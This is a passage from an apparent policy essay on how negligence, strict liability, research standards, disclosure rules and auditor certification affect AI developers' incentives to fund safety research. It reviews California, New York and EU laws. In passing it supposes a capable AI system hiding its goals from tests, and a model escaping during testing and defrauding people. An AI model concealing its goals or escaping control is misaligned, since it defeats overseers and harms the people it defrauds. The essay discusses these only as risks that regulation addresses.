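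Offering firms a choice of standards doesn't necessarily help. Endres and colleagues also test letting firms choose between a demanding standard with a large subsidy and an easier one with a small subsidy. The low-cost firm chooses the easier standard, which costs it 66.36 instead of 83.13. It loses only the larger subsidy by avoiding the demanding standard, because doing so no longer exposes it to damages.

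### Standards can reward the wrong research

Even if a standard leads to more research, it may be the wrong kind. Endres and Friehe show that a negligence rule can lead polluters to choose a type of technical change that is worse for society than the alternatives.

Suppose an AI developer can afford only one of two projects. One cuts the cost of the tests that courts require from $10 million to $5 million. The other is a training method that prevents $20 million of harm that those tests don't catch. A strictly liable developer chooses the training method. Under a negligence rule, a developer that passes the tests owes no damages either way, so it saves $5 million with the cheaper tests and nothing with the training method.

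A research standard could have the same effect if it named particular methods. Regulators can describe, and therefore require, a refinement of a known technique, but not a safe design that nobody has invented. Trout expects markets to undersupply the exploratory work that could produce such a design.

### Judging research effort and quality

In the pollution model, a court can check the one number that describes a firm's technology, but AI safety has no such number. A regulator could count spending, but companies would relabel other work as safety research. It could test the results, which would work reasonably well for checking whether a system makes unapproved payments but badly for detecting whether a very capable system is hiding its goals. Or it could ask experts to judge a company's research plans, as the British alignment fund does with grant applications. But choosing the best 60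 of 800 proposals is easier than proving that a company's programme is so poor that it breaks the law.

Courts are in a worse position than agencies because they usually act after somebody has been hurt and rarely reach a judgment. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that most American injury claims end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce no precedent. If AI catastrophes are rare, court decisions could take decades to establish how much research a careful developer does.

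A technology standard also has to account for spillovers, because a firm can use its rivals' findings to meet it. In the five-firm example, where the right standard is a technology level of 900, a firm that left the research to the others would be $190 million better off. If the firms are already strictly liable, missing the standard doesn't add to the damages they owe, so the fine would have to exceed $190 million. The agency would also need to know that 900 was the right level.

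An agency also can't observe how dangerous a developer believes its own system to be. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint, assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and finds that taxes on expected or actual harm then fail to produce the right amount of testing. Strict liability has the same problem because it works much like a tax on actual harm. Suppose society puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster at 1%, while the developer puts it at 0.1%. A finding that halves the chance is worth $50 million a year by society's estimate but only $5 million by the developer's. Multiplying damages by ten would correct this, but the government would need to know the developer's estimate to choose that multiple.

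Guerreiro and colleagues propose approval in two stages. A regulator first decides whether a developer can release a system to everyone or must test it on a limited group. If it requires a test, it uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release. The regulator relies on its own estimate of the risk rather than the developer's. The economists cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of this kind of testing.

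Approval rules work well for compelling tests of a particular system, since a regulator can withhold approval until it sees the results. They are much less suited to compelling general research. The model has only one developer, so it doesn't show whether approval rules would produce findings that rivals could use.

### The ratchet problem

If a company publishes a better safety method, the law may then require the company to use it. This is the ratchet problem, and it can make safety research a bad investment for a company that already meets the legal standard.

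Suppose a developer spends $2 million testing a system, which courts accept as due care, and the tested system still has an expected harm of $5 million. The developer then finds a more thorough method that costs $4 million and reduces the expected harm to $1 million. Under strict liability, its total cost falls from $7 million to $5 million, so it uses the method and has no legal reason to hide it. Under negligence, its cost doubles from $2 million to $4 million if it publishes the method and courts begin to require it.

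The developer could avoid this by keeping quiet, which its rivals might also prefer, or by not doing the research at all.

The ratchet can also work in the author's favour. If the author can use the method for $3 million while its rivals must spend $6 million, a higher standard gives it a competitive advantage. A company that owns a patent on the required method could gain even more. The problem is therefore most serious for methods that anyone can use at about the same cost, which also spread most easily.

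Lawmakers could reduce the problem by giving the developer that published the research a few years before courts or regulators could hold it to the higher standard. Its rivals would have to comply first, so publishing would give it an advantage. But courts would have to decide who had discovered what, and some of the developer's own customers and victims might wait longer for the safer method.

Agencies can create a ratchet as easily as courts can. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, describes a June version with two sets of standards, neither of which is in the final law. A minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law, while an "advanced safety standard" would have incorporated emerging best practices. A commission would have reviewed both at least once a year. Failing to meet a standard would not by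 itself have made a developer liable, which would have weakened both the ratchet and the incentive to aim for the advanced standard.

### What current laws require

None of the laws below requires developers to do general alignment or interpretability research. They mostly cover safety plans, tests and accidents.

| Law | Main duties | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents within 15 days | The public gets the framework, and the state gets the incident reports |
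| California's SB 813 (2026) | None for developers; the state sets up a system for approving expert auditors | Approved auditors describe their methods to the state every year |
| California's AB 1405 (2026) | AI auditors register and follow rules on independence and the content of reports | Auditors keep their reports for at least ten years |
| New York's RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | Large developers publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | The public gets the framework, and the state gets the incident reports |
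| The EU's AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office |

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so how much safety research it must carry out depends on how much it promises. The framework must also describe how the developer approaches national and international standards and agreed industry practices. This may help established methods spread, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to develop new ones.

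The EU's law comes closest to requiring research, since a developer may have to invent something to reduce a risk it has found. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds detailed procedures for assessing risks and, in many cases, calls for outside evaluators. But most of the results go to the AI Office. Developers that sign the code publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, so a rival may learn little about how a safeguard works.

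California's new audit law SB 813 doesn't require companies to hire an approved auditor or undergo an audit before they develop or release an AI system, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Another new law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register from January 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists what the auditors' reports must contain, including test results, the limits of the audit and how the company should fix any problems, but it doesn't list a requirement to publish the reports.

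SB 813 creates two ways for knowledge to spread. Approved auditors must send the state and the legislature an annual summary of their standards and methods, though they may remove trade secrets and security details. The state must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Better evaluation methods could spread between developers this way, but the law doesn't pay anyone to create them.

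### When disclosure helps

In the five-firm model, a general duty to publish research would not make anyone safer under strict liability alone, because each firm would cut its own research as it received more from its rivals. With the right subsidy, a duty that raised the spillover rate from 0.5 to 1 would increase the best possible net gain from $300 million to $500 million per firm. A government that requires publication should therefore expect to subsidize research too.

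Requiring developers to share what they learn from incidents discourages research less than requiring them to share other safety findings, because a developer often learns what went wrong while repairing its own system. It may still investigate less thoroughly if it knows that a regulator, and later a victim's lawyer, could read the results. A reporting law therefore works better if it also requires an investigation, or if somebody else can carry one out.

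A report that stays with a state agency can help the agency respond to an emergency, but it won't help other developers avoid the same mistake until someone turns it into a warning or guidance.

### California's proposals at the end of 2026

California is considering much stronger duties. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for mandatory standards and independent testing. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set the baseline and testing would cover training, development and release. Under such rules, a developer could no longer limit its obligations by writing a modest framework.

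UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. After the state ordered the shutdown of a dangerous model, its emergency office would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Other developers could learn from the accident through that guidance if it contained enough technical detail.

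Anthropic has proposed making more of the evaluators' work public. Its June 2026 framework, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, would have independent evaluators publish reviews of each developer's risk reports. The evaluators would have to protect confidential information, such as a model's design, but could otherwise publish their concerns fairly freely. Other researchers could then check the reasoning behind a safety claim, though they might not be able to reproduce the method.

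CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes several other recommendations:

- Developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- The state might assign auditors, because auditors who depend on developers for work feel pressure to stay on good terms with them.
- A surcharge on audit fees would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

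The surcharge is the part of these proposals closest to public research funding, since researchers could use the computers for safety work. But it would also make audits more expensive, which would be a poor idea while audits are voluntary. Even if audits were mandatory, developers would have a reason to look for cheaper ones.

As of early December, none of this was law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, including one to require safety evaluations. Newsom was planning an order to prepare state agencies for laws the legislature had not yet passed. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue strong standards, independent checks and full incident reporting.

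### Trading certification for protection from lawsuits

In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed rewarding developers that voluntarily accepted stricter oversight. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from injury and damage claims over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball thinks a developer should probably still be liable if, for example, its model escaped during testing and began defrauding people.

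Ball's protection would remove one reason to do research. Suppose misuse costs a strictly liable developer $40 million a year in damages, and a better defence against jailbreaks would halve that. The defence would save the developer $20 million a year, but under Ball's protection it would save nothing. Certified rivals wouldn't save anything either, so they would have no reason to buy a licence. Developers would pay for the research only if customers wanted it or the certifier required it.

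But the certifier would have a lot of bargaining power. A developer that would otherwise pay $40 million a year in damages should accept conditions costing up to that amount, and a certifier could include research and publication among them. Ball's list of safeguards includes research on alignment and control. He also expects a trusted intermediary to help developers share technical information without breaking antitrust law. If the certifier required research and publication, the protection would work like the exemption from damages in double negligence.

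Strict liability would make this bargain more valuable to developers. Under negligence, a developer that already takes due care expects to pay little for misuse, so it would be willing to give up little in exchange for protection. Ball is doubtful about relying on lawsuits. He notes that victims receive only about half of what American injury litigation pays out, compared with an estimated 85% under the government's vaccine injury programme. He also points to the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left many businesses unable to afford or even find insurance.

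California considered a version of this trade and mostly dropped it. Fathom, one of the organisations where Ball was a fellow, sponsored SB 813. Earlier versions of the bill, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. That gives auditors little power to demand research, and the evidence would matter even less under a strict liability law such as the Future of Life Institute's bill.

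Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly on cost, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards. Research would be one of the first things for them to cut, because its benefits spill over to others. If one certifier required its clients to fund a general interpretability project, a rival's clients could use the findings without paying, and developers would have a reason to switch. The government could prevent this by requiring every certifier to collect the same contribution to shared research. A developer could then avoid contributing only by giving up the protection.
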